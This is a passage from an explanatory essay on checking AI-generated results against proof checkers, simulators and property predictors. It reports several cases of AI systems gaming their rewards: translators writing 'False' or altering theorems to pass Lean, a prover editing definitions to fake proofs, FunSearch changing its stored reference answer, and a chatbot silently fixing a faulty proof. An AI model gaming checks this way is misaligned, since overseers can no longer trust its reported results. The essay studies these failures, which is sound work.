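Knowing how old a source is helps with facts that change. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for ten current share prices, its answers were off by 210% on average, and two matched prices from before the companies split their shares. With a live quote, it got all ten right. Their assistant discarded a quote after 60 seconds but kept its copy of a company's "latest" filing indefinitely, a fault they had not yet fixed.

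*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a system that records the order in which facts arrive and drops any fact that a later one replaces. Because this rule is fixed, a lookup takes about 2.1 seconds, compared with 16 to 18 seconds when a language model reranks or verifies the results. But *ChurnBench* (2026) points out that such a rule cannot update a stored total, because the total is not one of the facts the system tracks. A rule that always prefers the newest version would also let a recent false claim replace an older true one.

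A curated corpus, such as the database of PolitiFact summaries, keeps out most planted and machine-written pages. Its main drawback is that it can lead a verifier to reject true claims, since the Wikipedia articles in the biography test supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. Someone also has to keep it current. The corpus may not be independent of the generator either, because language models learn from Wikipedia, and an error there can reach the generator through training and the verifier through search.

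A search engine can also filter pages when it ranks its results. In the experiment with misleading articles, the language-model ranker kept almost all of them out of the top ten, while BM25 let up to a quarter through. Yu and colleagues consider such rankers too resource-intensive for large search systems to rely on. They suggest screening pages before they enter the index, for example by flagging fluent text that names few sources, but they did not test this.

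The ranker's success may also not carry over to errors it shares with the writer of an article. GPT-5-nano both ranked the pages and wrote the misleading articles, under instructions to replace true facts with false ones, so it could often have recognized the falsehoods. It would be less likely to detect an error it would make itself, and a ranker that judges pages by what it learned in training may even demote the page that corrects the error. The same ranker did not demote the well-written AI articles, which filled 80% of its top results.

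Removing all AI-written pages would be a blunter filter, since it would also discard many accurate ones. Druck and Smith note that detectors are good at recognizing purely machine-written text, but deliberate disguise and unfamiliar models easily fool them. Even a few misses could matter, because one article written by the model itself can be enough to make its answers uniform. The filter would also miss an article that someone writes by hand after asking a chatbot for the best films of all time, even though the list still comes from the model.

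## Proof checkers and the translation of the claim

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof runs to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read in a day. But it is written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

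A proof checker like Lean doesn't search documents, so an outdated or false page can't affect its result. Its weak point is the step before the check, when someone has to turn the claim into a formal statement.

### What the check establishes

A Lean proof comes with definitions and a formal statement of the theorem. Lean breaks the proof into small steps, and a program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and from the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The kernel cannot confirm that a definition called "prime" describes prime numbers, or that the theorem is the one its author announced. People still have to check the axioms, the definitions and the statement.

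The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four requirements. The statement had to be right, the files had to compile, the theorem in them had to match the statement exactly, and the proof had to be valid. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement.

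Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, an author could add the hypothesis itself as an axiom, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, because changing a definition can change what a theorem means without changing its text. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a search of all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

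Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so the model family that found the proof also helped check it. This matters little here because the kernels give the verdict, and dozens of people compiled the files and got the same result. It would be a serious weakness if a language model gave the verdict. On November 25, other Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

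The kernels check the proof but do not explain it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the proof still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses, so confidence in the theorem currently comes more from the computer checks than from human understanding.

### The part that people have to read

Under Mathlib's statement, any complex number *s* at which the zeta function, ζ, equals 0 must have a real part of 1/2, with exceptions for the negative even numbers and for *s* = 1. Together with the related statements that Alpöge also proved, there are about twenty lines to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes one condition at a time and uses Lean to prove what changes. For example, without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false because ζ(−2) = 0.

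The exception for *s* = 1 comes from a Lean convention. In ordinary mathematics, ζ has no value at 1. A Lean function needs a value everywhere, and Lean sets 1/0 to 0, which happens to make ζ(1) about −0.977. David Loeffler's first version of the statement lacked this exception, and two other mathematicians pointed out the risk. If Lean's value for ζ(1) had been 0, the formal statement would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true.

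Loeffler and Stoll described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make this proof succeed.

### Can the kernel be wrong?

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a bug that Lean's developers have since fixed. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, also accepted the proof because of a second, unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because the relevant code was ported from it. Programs can therefore share errors too, especially when one copies another.

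Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura is more positive about independent checkers, since getting an invalid proof past both kernels took two distinct bugs. His *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) introduces two stronger checkers. One is con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent, and the other is con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so con-leche is not completely independent of the official kernel. Both new kernels accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

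Training could in principle reward a model for finding such bugs, but Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. Mistakes in the formal statement are much more common.

### How a translation changes a claim

Even a translation that looks literal can change a claim. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The claim that *n* − 3 is at least 0 for every natural number *n* is false in ordinary arithmetic, since *n* = 2 gives −1. With Lean's natural-number subtraction, the same formula is true, and the kernel accepts a proof of it.

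A translator can turn any false claim into a true but empty theorem by adding two conditions that conflict. For example, every whole number that is greater than 1 and less than 0 is prime, because there are no such numbers.

Other mistakes make a true claim unprovable. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret Lean proofs, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. If the translator writes "natural numbers" instead, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A verifier using this version would wrongly reject the theorem. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous for training, because they produce false acceptances.

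### How often translations are faithful

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation compiles if Lean can interpret it, even if its meaning is wrong. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore compared the meaning of each compiling translation with the original, and both had to score it at least 9 out of 10 for it to pass. Other judges work in smaller steps, such as the one in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), which first lists the original's conditions and conclusions and then checks each against the formal version.

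The table shows how many translations compiled and how many the judges also accepted. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the last two rows.

| Translator | Compiles | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without tools | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 48.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback | 89.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with both, plus drafts from a specialized model | 87.2% | 57.7% |
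| GPT-6 Astra without tools | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without tools | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Compiler feedback lets a model try a statement in Lean, read the error messages and revise it. Averaged across tool settings, this raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but translations that the judges rejected accounted for 22 of those points. Some revisions compile because they change the meaning of the statement. In one theorem, a function has a logarithm exactly when two conditions both hold, but the translation made the second condition always true.

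The GPT-5.2 system with every tool produced 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. Three people reviewed all 67 and confirmed 54 as errors, so nearly a quarter of the 227 statements compiled with the wrong meaning.

The newer models had far fewer detected errors. Two language models reviewed the 54 rejected translations from these models and attributed only 4 of the rejections to bad translations and most of the others to mistakes by the judge. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

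The judges were cautious overall, which is the safer bias for a reward. In separate samples, people confirmed about 96% of the judges' acceptances but only 77% to 81% of their rejections. The second judge added little, since Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Human reviewers missed errors too. In one case, most of them approved a translation that had dropped the condition *a* ≤ *b*, and Lean confirmed that the statement was false without it.

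*Paper2Lean* (2026) tested translation on whole research papers. Experts judged 473 of 494 statements from 20 papers faithful (95.7%), and the 21 errors all came from seven of the papers. The system could revise a statement while trying to prove it. Narrowing the original claim can make the proof succeed, so the experts compared the final versions with the papers.

### Proof success as a reward

Training a model to prove theorems takes many formal statements. The dataset behind *Aristotle* (2025), a theorem-proving system, was too large to translate by hand, so its developers used software to translate it. A developer might want to reward such a translator whenever the proof checker Lean accepts its output.

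In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a translator with a reward for compiling alone. The translator learned to write the single word "False" as the theorem, whatever the problem was. This compiled every time because Lean accepts a placeholder in place of a proof. When the only reward came from a language model that compared meanings, the translator copied the problem in ordinary English, which passed that check 75% of the time but almost never compiled.

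Combining the two rewards produced useful translations. Human reviewers approved 38.8% of the compiling translations they examined, while a language-model judge approved 50.4%. If the samples were comparable, at least 23% of the judge's approvals were wrong. Huang and colleagues found no evidence of reward hacking, since the gap was about as large for a system they had not trained with this reward. That is some evidence that training did not make the problem worse, but the judge approved too many translations from both systems.

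Requiring a complete proof would rule out the statement "False", but it would favor statements that are easy to prove. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) treats provability as a sign of good translation. It reports that a prover succeeded on 4,940 of its model's 10,000 statements and 4,549 of another model's. Better translations could explain the difference, but weaker statements or impossible conditions would also raise the count.

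A reward can discourage easy statements and still fail. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, had one model invent Lean problems to help another learn to solve a fixed set of harder ones. A problem earned nothing if the solver never proved it or if it was among the easiest 30%. Otherwise, its reward was

1 − (share of attempts that succeeded).

With this reward alone, the share of invented problems whose conclusions joined alternatives with "or" rose to more than 80%. The conclusions also became long and convoluted, and the problems stopped helping the solver. The kernel's checks were correct, but the reward did not measure whether a theorem was worth proving.

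Bailey and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward by a third model's score for relevance and clarity. This kept the problems close in style to the originals. The third model started from the same base model as the other two, so it could share their weaknesses. But the researchers had read many generated problems themselves and adjusted the third model's instructions to penalize the flaws they found.

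Models that write proofs can also exploit a statement they can change. In *GAR* (2025), a prover trained without a penalty for altering theorems simplified them, and by the fourth training step it had changed 74% of them at least once. With the penalty, the rate stayed below 40%. The reward in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) included a check that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could still edit the definitions and commands around it. The model learned to produce fake proofs this way, and the developers then closed the loophole. Comparing Mathlib with its official files, as Sutherland did, guards against the same kind of edit.

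### OpenAI's manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, and about 45% came with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that Lean has checked its main result. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, a lesser result.

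Some formal statements are also hard for people to check. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system could prove it. This is reasonable evidence against many mistakes, because a wrong definition that left a group off the list would make the theorem false. But a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal that error.

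A correct formal proof also does not show that the written argument it was meant to translate is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot was supposed to translate that argument into Lean, but it corrected the factors to (x − 1)²(x + 1) without saying so and returned a valid proof. A verifier that graded written reasoning by checking such a translation would reward the faulty argument.

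Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof about fluid motion that OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). An estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five, so the formal proof does not confirm the paper's stronger estimate. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem.

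### Who writes the statement

A proof checker is the strongest tool available to a verifier when people write the statement to be proved and the generator cannot change it. No language model has to choose a query, interpret the result or decide whether it supports the claim. A proof based on a misconception will fail even if another model shares the generator's misconception. People need to check the statement only once, and the checker's kernel can then check any number of attempted proofs.

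Statements written by people can still be wrong. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit that found systematic differences between the informal and formal versions of problems in miniF2F, a standard collection. The wording of a problem can also allow an unintended solution. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. A generator could learn to exploit such flaws, but people can correct a fixed statement once they notice the problem.

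If a model translates the claim into the formal statement, errors it shares with the generator can still pass the check. Suppose a generator claims that every continuous function on an interval is bounded. This is false, because 1/*x* is continuous on the interval between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints, but grows without limit near 0. The claim is true for closed intervals, which include their endpoints, and that version is a familiar textbook theorem. A verifier that remembers the theorem may write "closed interval" in Lean, prove the theorem and accept the false claim. The proof then makes the mistake look better supported, as a calculator's result does when the formula is wrong.

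A second model can judge whether the translation matches the original claim, but the kernel cannot correct that judge's mistakes. Suppose 30 of 100 compiling translations are wrong, and the judge accepts 3 of them along with 63 of the 70 faithful ones. About 5% of the accepted statements are then wrong. If training leads the translator to make mistakes that the judge tends to miss, so that the judge accepts 15 of the 30 wrong translations, the share rises to 19%, even if every proof is valid.

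## Solar structures designed against an optics simulator

A proof checker follows exact rules, but a scientific simulator approximates the system it represents. Its developers choose which effects to include and how finely to calculate them, usually with ordinary designs in mind. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model search for solar structures that scored well on an optics simulator, but the first designs to score very highly could not have worked in reality.

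### The task and the score

A solar panel lying flat catches little light when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, the sun is about 20° above the horizon, and the panel catches only a third of the light it would catch if it faced the sun. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues proposed arranging panels in three dimensions, so that some face the sun at any hour. One of their designs, the Open Cube, has panels on the floor and four walls of a cube without a lid. It generates 2.24 times as much energy in a day as a flat panel on the same base.

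Brenner and colleagues looked for a better structure with Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program to raise its score. Here the program listed the corner coordinates of each triangular panel in the structure. The score was the energy the structure would generate on June 21 in Boston.

The simulator calculates this energy at six-minute intervals. It divides each panel into small cells, follows a ray from the center of each cell toward the sun, and checks whether another panel blocks the ray. The power from the lit part of a panel is

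T(θ) × I × cos θ × A × 0.12,

where I is the strength of the sunlight, A is the lit area, θ is the angle between the sun's rays and a line perpendicular to the panel, T(θ) is the fraction of the light that enters the panel, and 0.12 is the efficiency of the solar cells. The simulator also follows reflected light for one bounce.

The simulator's formulas come from standard optics, and no language model takes part in the scoring, so there was no reason to expect the simulator to make the same mistakes as the language model. But Antigravity, Google's coding agent, found several small errors in the simulator's original code from the 2012 work, including a wrong refraction angle for light on its second bounce.

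### Floating panels and missing shadows

The first search found designs that scored about four times as high as the flat panel. Some of their panels hung in midair about 10 m up, and light passed underneath to reach other panels. The simulator calculated only what happened to the light, so panels needed no support.

Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a connectivity check. The check starts with the panels that touch the ground and keeps adding panels that share a corner with one already included, until it can add no more. If any panel is left over, the design receives a large penalty.

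But the missing supports may not explain the whole score. No structure can absorb more light than falls on the box that contains it. For a cube 20 m on a side, the simulator's formula for the strength of sunlight puts that limit at about 2.6 times the flat panel's energy. (The paper describes the box as 10 m high, but the instructions to ERA allow 20 m, and the Open Cube's score would be impossible at 10 m.) A score of four is too high even for floating panels if they stayed inside the box, so either some panels reached beyond it or the simulator was already missing some shadows.

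Brenner and colleagues mention designs that avoided shade by going outside the box, but don't give those designs' scores. ERA's instructions now include a warning that any coordinate outside the box reduces the score to zero.

With the connectivity check in place, the search found another way to score highly, using slivers less than a millimeter wide and stacks of overlapping panels with tiny gaps between them. The simulator did not treat such closely spaced panels as obstacles, so light passed through the upper panel to the one below. If both panels count as fully lit, the simulator credits the structure with twice the energy from the same sunlight.

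Ray-tracing programs commonly ignore obstacles very close to a ray's starting point, because rounding errors could otherwise make a panel shade itself. This rule is harmless when panels are meters apart. Brenner and colleagues do not report how much the stacked panels gained, but they added a penalty for overlapping panels before the final searches.

### Search, inspection and repair

This became a regular cycle. ERA searched for high-scoring designs, and Antigravity and a human expert checked the results for violations of physics. Antigravity then changed the simulator or the scoring rules, and ERA searched again.

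Such an inspection works best when a design looks absurd or its score is implausibly high. It is much less likely to catch a numerical error that adds 2% to the score of a sensible-looking design. A repair may block only the version of the problem that someone noticed. For example, the connectivity check treats a large panel as supported if it touches the rest of the structure at a single corner, although a real panel would need a stronger joint.

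*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories about evolutionary algorithms, which vary a set of designs at random and keep the best. One story describes a similar cycle that ended early. Physicists wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy formula allowed. After they corrected the formula, the algorithm found a different violation of physics, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

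### How the final designs held up

After the repairs, ERA searched under three limits on total panel area. The table gives each design's daily energy relative to the flat panel. The paper's absolute figures, in milliwatt-hours, are far too small for a base 20 m wide, so the ratios are more informative.

| Design | Panel area allowed, relative to the base | Daily energy, relative to flat panel |
|---|---|---|
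| Flat panel | 1 | 1.00 |
| High Table (two walls and a roof) | 3 | 1.99 |
| Open Cube (designed by people) | 5 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity with a dividing wall | 5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted Waffle (a dense grid of partitions) | 20 | 2.29 |

The most useful result is probably the High Table, which generates 89% of the Open Cube's energy with 40% less panel area. With equal area, the best new design beat the cube by only 2.9%. The Tilted Waffle could use four times as much area and still did slightly worse than the cavity, partly because the cavity already reaches about 90% of the energy ceiling.

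All the final designs are below the ceiling, so none of their scores implies an impossible amount of light. But the same simulator guided the search and produced the final scores, and Brenner and colleagues report no check with a different simulator or a physical model. A remaining error of a few percent could account for the cavity's entire lead over the cube.

The score was also narrower than the real goal because it covered a single day, June 21, which Brenner and colleagues chose for illustration. The search fitted the design to that day. The Waffle's partitions tilt 19° to the south, which matches the sun's angle from the vertical at noon on June 21. In late December, that angle is about 66°.

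An independent check can show how much of a gain holds up. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra redesign a stent, a small metal tube that holds an artery open, to reduce strain in the metal as the stent expands. One design had 25% less strain than the original in the simulator used for the search, but only 14% less in a more detailed simulator that the model had never used.

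Both simulators showed an improvement, but it was little more than half as large in the second. The difference may not have come from the model exploiting flaws in the first simulator, because the second also covered damage to the metal and the crimping of the stent before it expands. The model also had few chances to find flaws, since each search allowed only 15 simulations. Each stent simulation took about two hours. The detailed check took 17 to 39 hours, which is too slow to guide a search but manageable for a final design.

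### Why search finds the flaws

A simulator can be accurate on every design its developers try and still be wrong about an optimized one. Suppose a flaw in the simulator doubles the score of one design in 1,000. A test on 100 ordinary designs has a 90% chance of missing the flaw. A search through 5,000 random designs has a 99% chance of finding an affected design, and will then probably select it because it has the highest score. A guided search can find the flaw sooner because it keeps any small change that brings a design closer to the flaw and raises its score.

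Many of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected involve an approximation, a missing constraint or limited numerical resolution. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. The simulator used a simple approximation of motion that worked well at normal speeds but accumulated errors at high ones, so some creatures gained energy from nothing by twitching small body parts very quickly. In another project, an algorithm designed a lens system that performed twice as well as earlier solutions, but one lens was more than 20 m thick because nobody had limited its thickness.

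In a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, an algorithm was supposed to brake the aircraft gently. It instead learned to produce a force too large for the computer to store, so the recorded value rolled over to zero and the scoring rule counted it as a perfectly gentle stop.

These evolutionary algorithms found the simulators' errors by trial and error. They could not have inherited them, because they had learned nothing from text. The same can happen when a language model searches for designs. Its mistakes and the simulator's may be completely independent at the start, but the search keeps the designs that the simulator overrates, until the best-scoring designs are mostly ones that both get wrong. An error correlation measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the correlation afterward, and choosing a generator from another company would not prevent this. Searches can also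 exploit the errors of learned predictors, such as those for the properties of molecules.

### Real results and false ones

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 more recent cases, including several from science. In one, researchers trained a controller for the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable, to the physicists' surprise, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that method again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it successfully. The first controller did solve the problem, but its reward did not account for wear on the machine.

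FunSearch, a mathematical system, uses a language model to write programs and scores their output automatically. On the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can choose from a grid with no three in a line, it led to the largest improvement in a known lower bound in 20 years. But FunSearch also repeatedly exploited flaws in its scoring, for example by returning unusual kinds of numbers that the scoring program handled wrongly. In one case, it found where the computer stored the reference answer and changed that answer to make the task easier.

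A result that seems impossible can also be right. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn used a program to search for optical experiments that would link the states of several photons. Krenn expected at most nine linked states from the available equipment, since each of two photon pairs could be in three states, but the program found a design with ten.

After several days of discussion, Krenn understood that the program had made it impossible to tell which of two crystals had produced the photons, and that this uncertainty supplied the extra state. The method resembled a known experiment from the early 1990s and led to new theory. Other groups have since confirmed parts of that theory in the laboratory. A rule that rejected every score above the expected limit would have discarded the discovery. The limit of nine was Krenn's estimate, but the ceiling for the solar structures follows from the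 conservation of energy.

### Limits from physics and targets to match

Ding and Do (2026) built such a limit into the scoring in *NeutronGym*. They had language models set the dimensions of instruments used to study materials with neutron beams, and a simulator scored the results. One task was to send as many scattered neutrons as possible to a detector. With the widest possible openings, part of the original beam leaked around the block meant to stop it, and the simulator counted those neutrons as signal. One such design scored 11,992 times the target.

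The same flaw had affected the targets. Ding and Do had used an ordinary optimization program to find a good solution for each version of the task, and 22 of the 35 stored solutions were leaks. They added a geometric check for leaks. The scoring also rejects any intensity more than 10% above what the source can physically deliver, but a false gain below that limit still passes this test.

They also changed the task. The model now receives measurements from a hidden instrument, such as the width and spread of its beam, and has to find dimensions that reproduce them to within a few percent, so an impossibly bright beam earns no extra reward. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on one such task from 11.3% to 76.7%.

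Ding and Do had earlier seen an even larger gain, from 18.0% to 98.7%, on a task that rewarded the highest score. They then found that a rule that copied two numbers from the instructions solved 96.3% of that task without any model. The simulator worked correctly, but the task required almost no design.

### Questions with known answers

SIM2REASON (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026, *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*) uses the physics simulator MuJoCo to create exam questions instead of design tasks. A program assembles a random scene from parts such as blocks, pulleys and ramps, runs the simulation, and asks for a value such as a block's speed after three seconds. The language model answers without using the simulator and earns a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulated value.

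The researchers trained several models on these questions and tested them on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. Qwen3-30B improved from 35.6% to 40.0%, about three problems, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B improved from 5.7% to 13.2%. The largest gain was on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, where Qwen2.5-32B rose from 34.4% to 52.3%. People wrote all of these test problems, so the models must have learned more than MuJoCo's peculiarities.

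A model trained with SIM2REASON can't search for simulator flaws in the way that produced the solar exploits, because it never chooses the scene and can submit only a number. By contrast, in an earlier experiment described by Dharna and colleagues, agents playing hide-and-seek in MuJoCo could move objects freely, and they learned to push a ramp through a wall by hitting a corner at the right angle.

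The simulator can still get a scene wrong, in which case training rewards the wrong answer. To reduce this risk, the researchers cut off each recording at any sudden jump in acceleration, which can mean that a block has hit a pulley or fallen off a surface in a way the scene was not built to handle. This catches abrupt failures but could miss a simulation that gradually becomes inaccurate.

A model can also get the right number for the wrong reason. In one example, a block slides on a movable wedge, and treating the two as a single object happens to give the correct answer. The researchers tested for such shortcuts by removing parts of each scene or gluing them together and running the simulation again. They dropped any question whose answer stayed the same, which removed about 15% of the questions. Without this filtering, Qwen2.5-3B reached 7.1% on the olympiad problems instead of 13.2%.

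The 5% tolerance allows other shortcuts. Suppose a question asks how long a pendulum takes to complete a swing that starts 45° from the vertical. The textbook formula, which is accurate only for small swings, gives a time about 4% too short, so a model that uses it still receives the full reward. A stricter tolerance would catch this error but would also reject some correct answers, because the simulator's values are approximate.

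The method also works only for questions with a single answer that someone can calculate in advance. The question of which solar structure is best within a given box has no such answer, so a search for the best structure still has to rely on a score.

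## Molecules designed against property predictors

The optics simulator calculated its scores from known laws of light. Chemists have no comparable way to calculate many properties that matter in a drug, such as whether it blocks a particular protein. They can make the molecule and measure it, but that is far too slow for a program that proposes thousands of candidates. Many design programs therefore depend on a property predictor, a model trained on measured compounds to estimate a property from a molecule's structure.

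The generator usually writes a molecule as text, often in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is CCO. A scoring program reads the structure, and its output is the reward. The program may be a property predictor, a docking program or a simple formula. A docking program tries the molecule in many positions inside a protein's pocket and estimates how tightly it would bind in the best one. A simple formula might estimate how oily the molecule is by adding up contributions from its atoms.

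As with the solar structures, no language model judges the result, and the main danger is that the search will find molecules whose scores are misleadingly high.

### What a predictor learns from a few compounds

The best-known test of this problem used random forests of 100 decision trees each as predictors. The software turns a molecule into a list of 1,024 ones and zeros, which record whether it contains particular small groups of atoms. Each tree uses this list to classify the molecule as active or inactive, and the score is the share of trees that classify it as active. One data set, for a protein called EGFR that some cancer drugs block, contains 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so a predictor trained on half of the data is trained on about 20 active molecules.

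The trees learn which groups of atoms happen to separate those 20 molecules from the rest, based on very few examples. This can work on similar molecules. But a generator can also combine the groups that raise the score into a molecule unlike any in the data, and that molecule may still score high because the training data contains no examples that would lower its score.

Molecules that a predictor rates as active often turn out to be inactive once chemists make and test them, according to the drug-design company Iktos in its summary of *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023). Iktos attributes this mostly to over-optimization, in which the predicted score keeps rising while the real one stagnates or falls.

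Predictors that model the protein's structure have a related problem. *DBMol* (2026) uses a structure-prediction model, Boltz, to adjust an approximate representation of a molecule until it seems to fit a protein's pocket, then converts the result into an actual molecule. Preserving more of Boltz's adjustments raised the success rate, but fewer of the molecules were chemically valid. Optimizing for too long also reduced validity.

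### Scoring the results with a second predictor

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, introduced a simple way to detect over-optimization. For each of three proteins (EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2), they split the known molecules into two halves and trained three predictors. The first was trained on one half and guided the generator. Two control predictors, one trained on the same half with a different random seed and the other on the second half, scored the generated molecules without influencing the search.

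For all three proteins and all three types of generator, the score used for optimization rose above both control scores. All three should have risen together if the molecules were becoming more active. The gap was larger for the control trained on the second half of the data, whose score sometimes stopped rising or fell. More of the error therefore came from the particular molecules in the training data than from randomness in the training.

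*An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the experiment, also lists chemical faults in the high-scoring molecules, including reactive groups, nitrogen-fluorine bonds, and long chains of atoms other than carbon that chemists could not realistically make.

Ordinary random error in the predictor can produce such a gap. Suppose a search examines 1,000 molecules that all have a true score of 0.3, and the predictor's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring molecule will score about 0.62 on average. A control predictor with independent errors will give it about 0.3, revealing the whole overstatement. But if the two predictors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the control will give it about 0.46 and reveal only half the overstatement.

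The test therefore detects only errors that the predictors do not share. Both halves of the data came from the same public database, so if the original laboratory tests wrongly labeled a type of molecule active, all three scores could be too high for that type.

### Was the generator to blame?

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, argue that the gap came from the predictors. They set aside a tenth of each data set, added close variants of those molecules, and scored them all before generating anything. Among the highest-scoring molecules, the scores from the optimization predictor and the control trained on the second half already differed by about 0.3 on average. For EGFR, the best molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the optimization predictor but below 0.2 with this control.

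A generator that stayed among ordinary molecules and picked the high scorers would therefore also produce a large gap. Langevin and colleagues used the optimization scores to calculate the range of control scores to expect at each stage of the search, and the actual control scores stayed within that range.

They conclude that disagreement between the predictors explains the gap. Their result more directly supports a weaker claim they also make, that the gap can appear without the generators exploiting anything. The expected ranges seem to describe individual molecules, while the search curves are averages, so the comparison could miss a moderate additional gap.

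They then tested two cases in which the predictors agreed from the beginning. For JAK2, they used 200 trees instead of 100 and required each tree to base its votes on at least three training molecules. For another protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half. The gap largely disappeared in both cases.

This is encouraging, but they also changed where the search began. The original generators started from a random sample of a large database, while these started from molecules like those in the predictors' training data. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed. Pairing similar molecules also makes the two halves nearly interchangeable. Predictors trained on them should share more mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a molecule is active.

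Even when the scores agreed, one generator produced molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds. Langevin and colleagues consider such structures unsuitable as drugs and treat them as a largely separate problem from diverging scores. A second activity predictor cannot be expected to catch these structures, because neither predictor was trained to judge which molecules chemists can make or would want.

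The source of the gap matters most for choosing a remedy. If the predictors cause most of it, better data should help more than a less aggressive search. Whatever the cause, a developer who trusts the optimization score will overestimate how good the molecules are.

### ether0 and its loopholes

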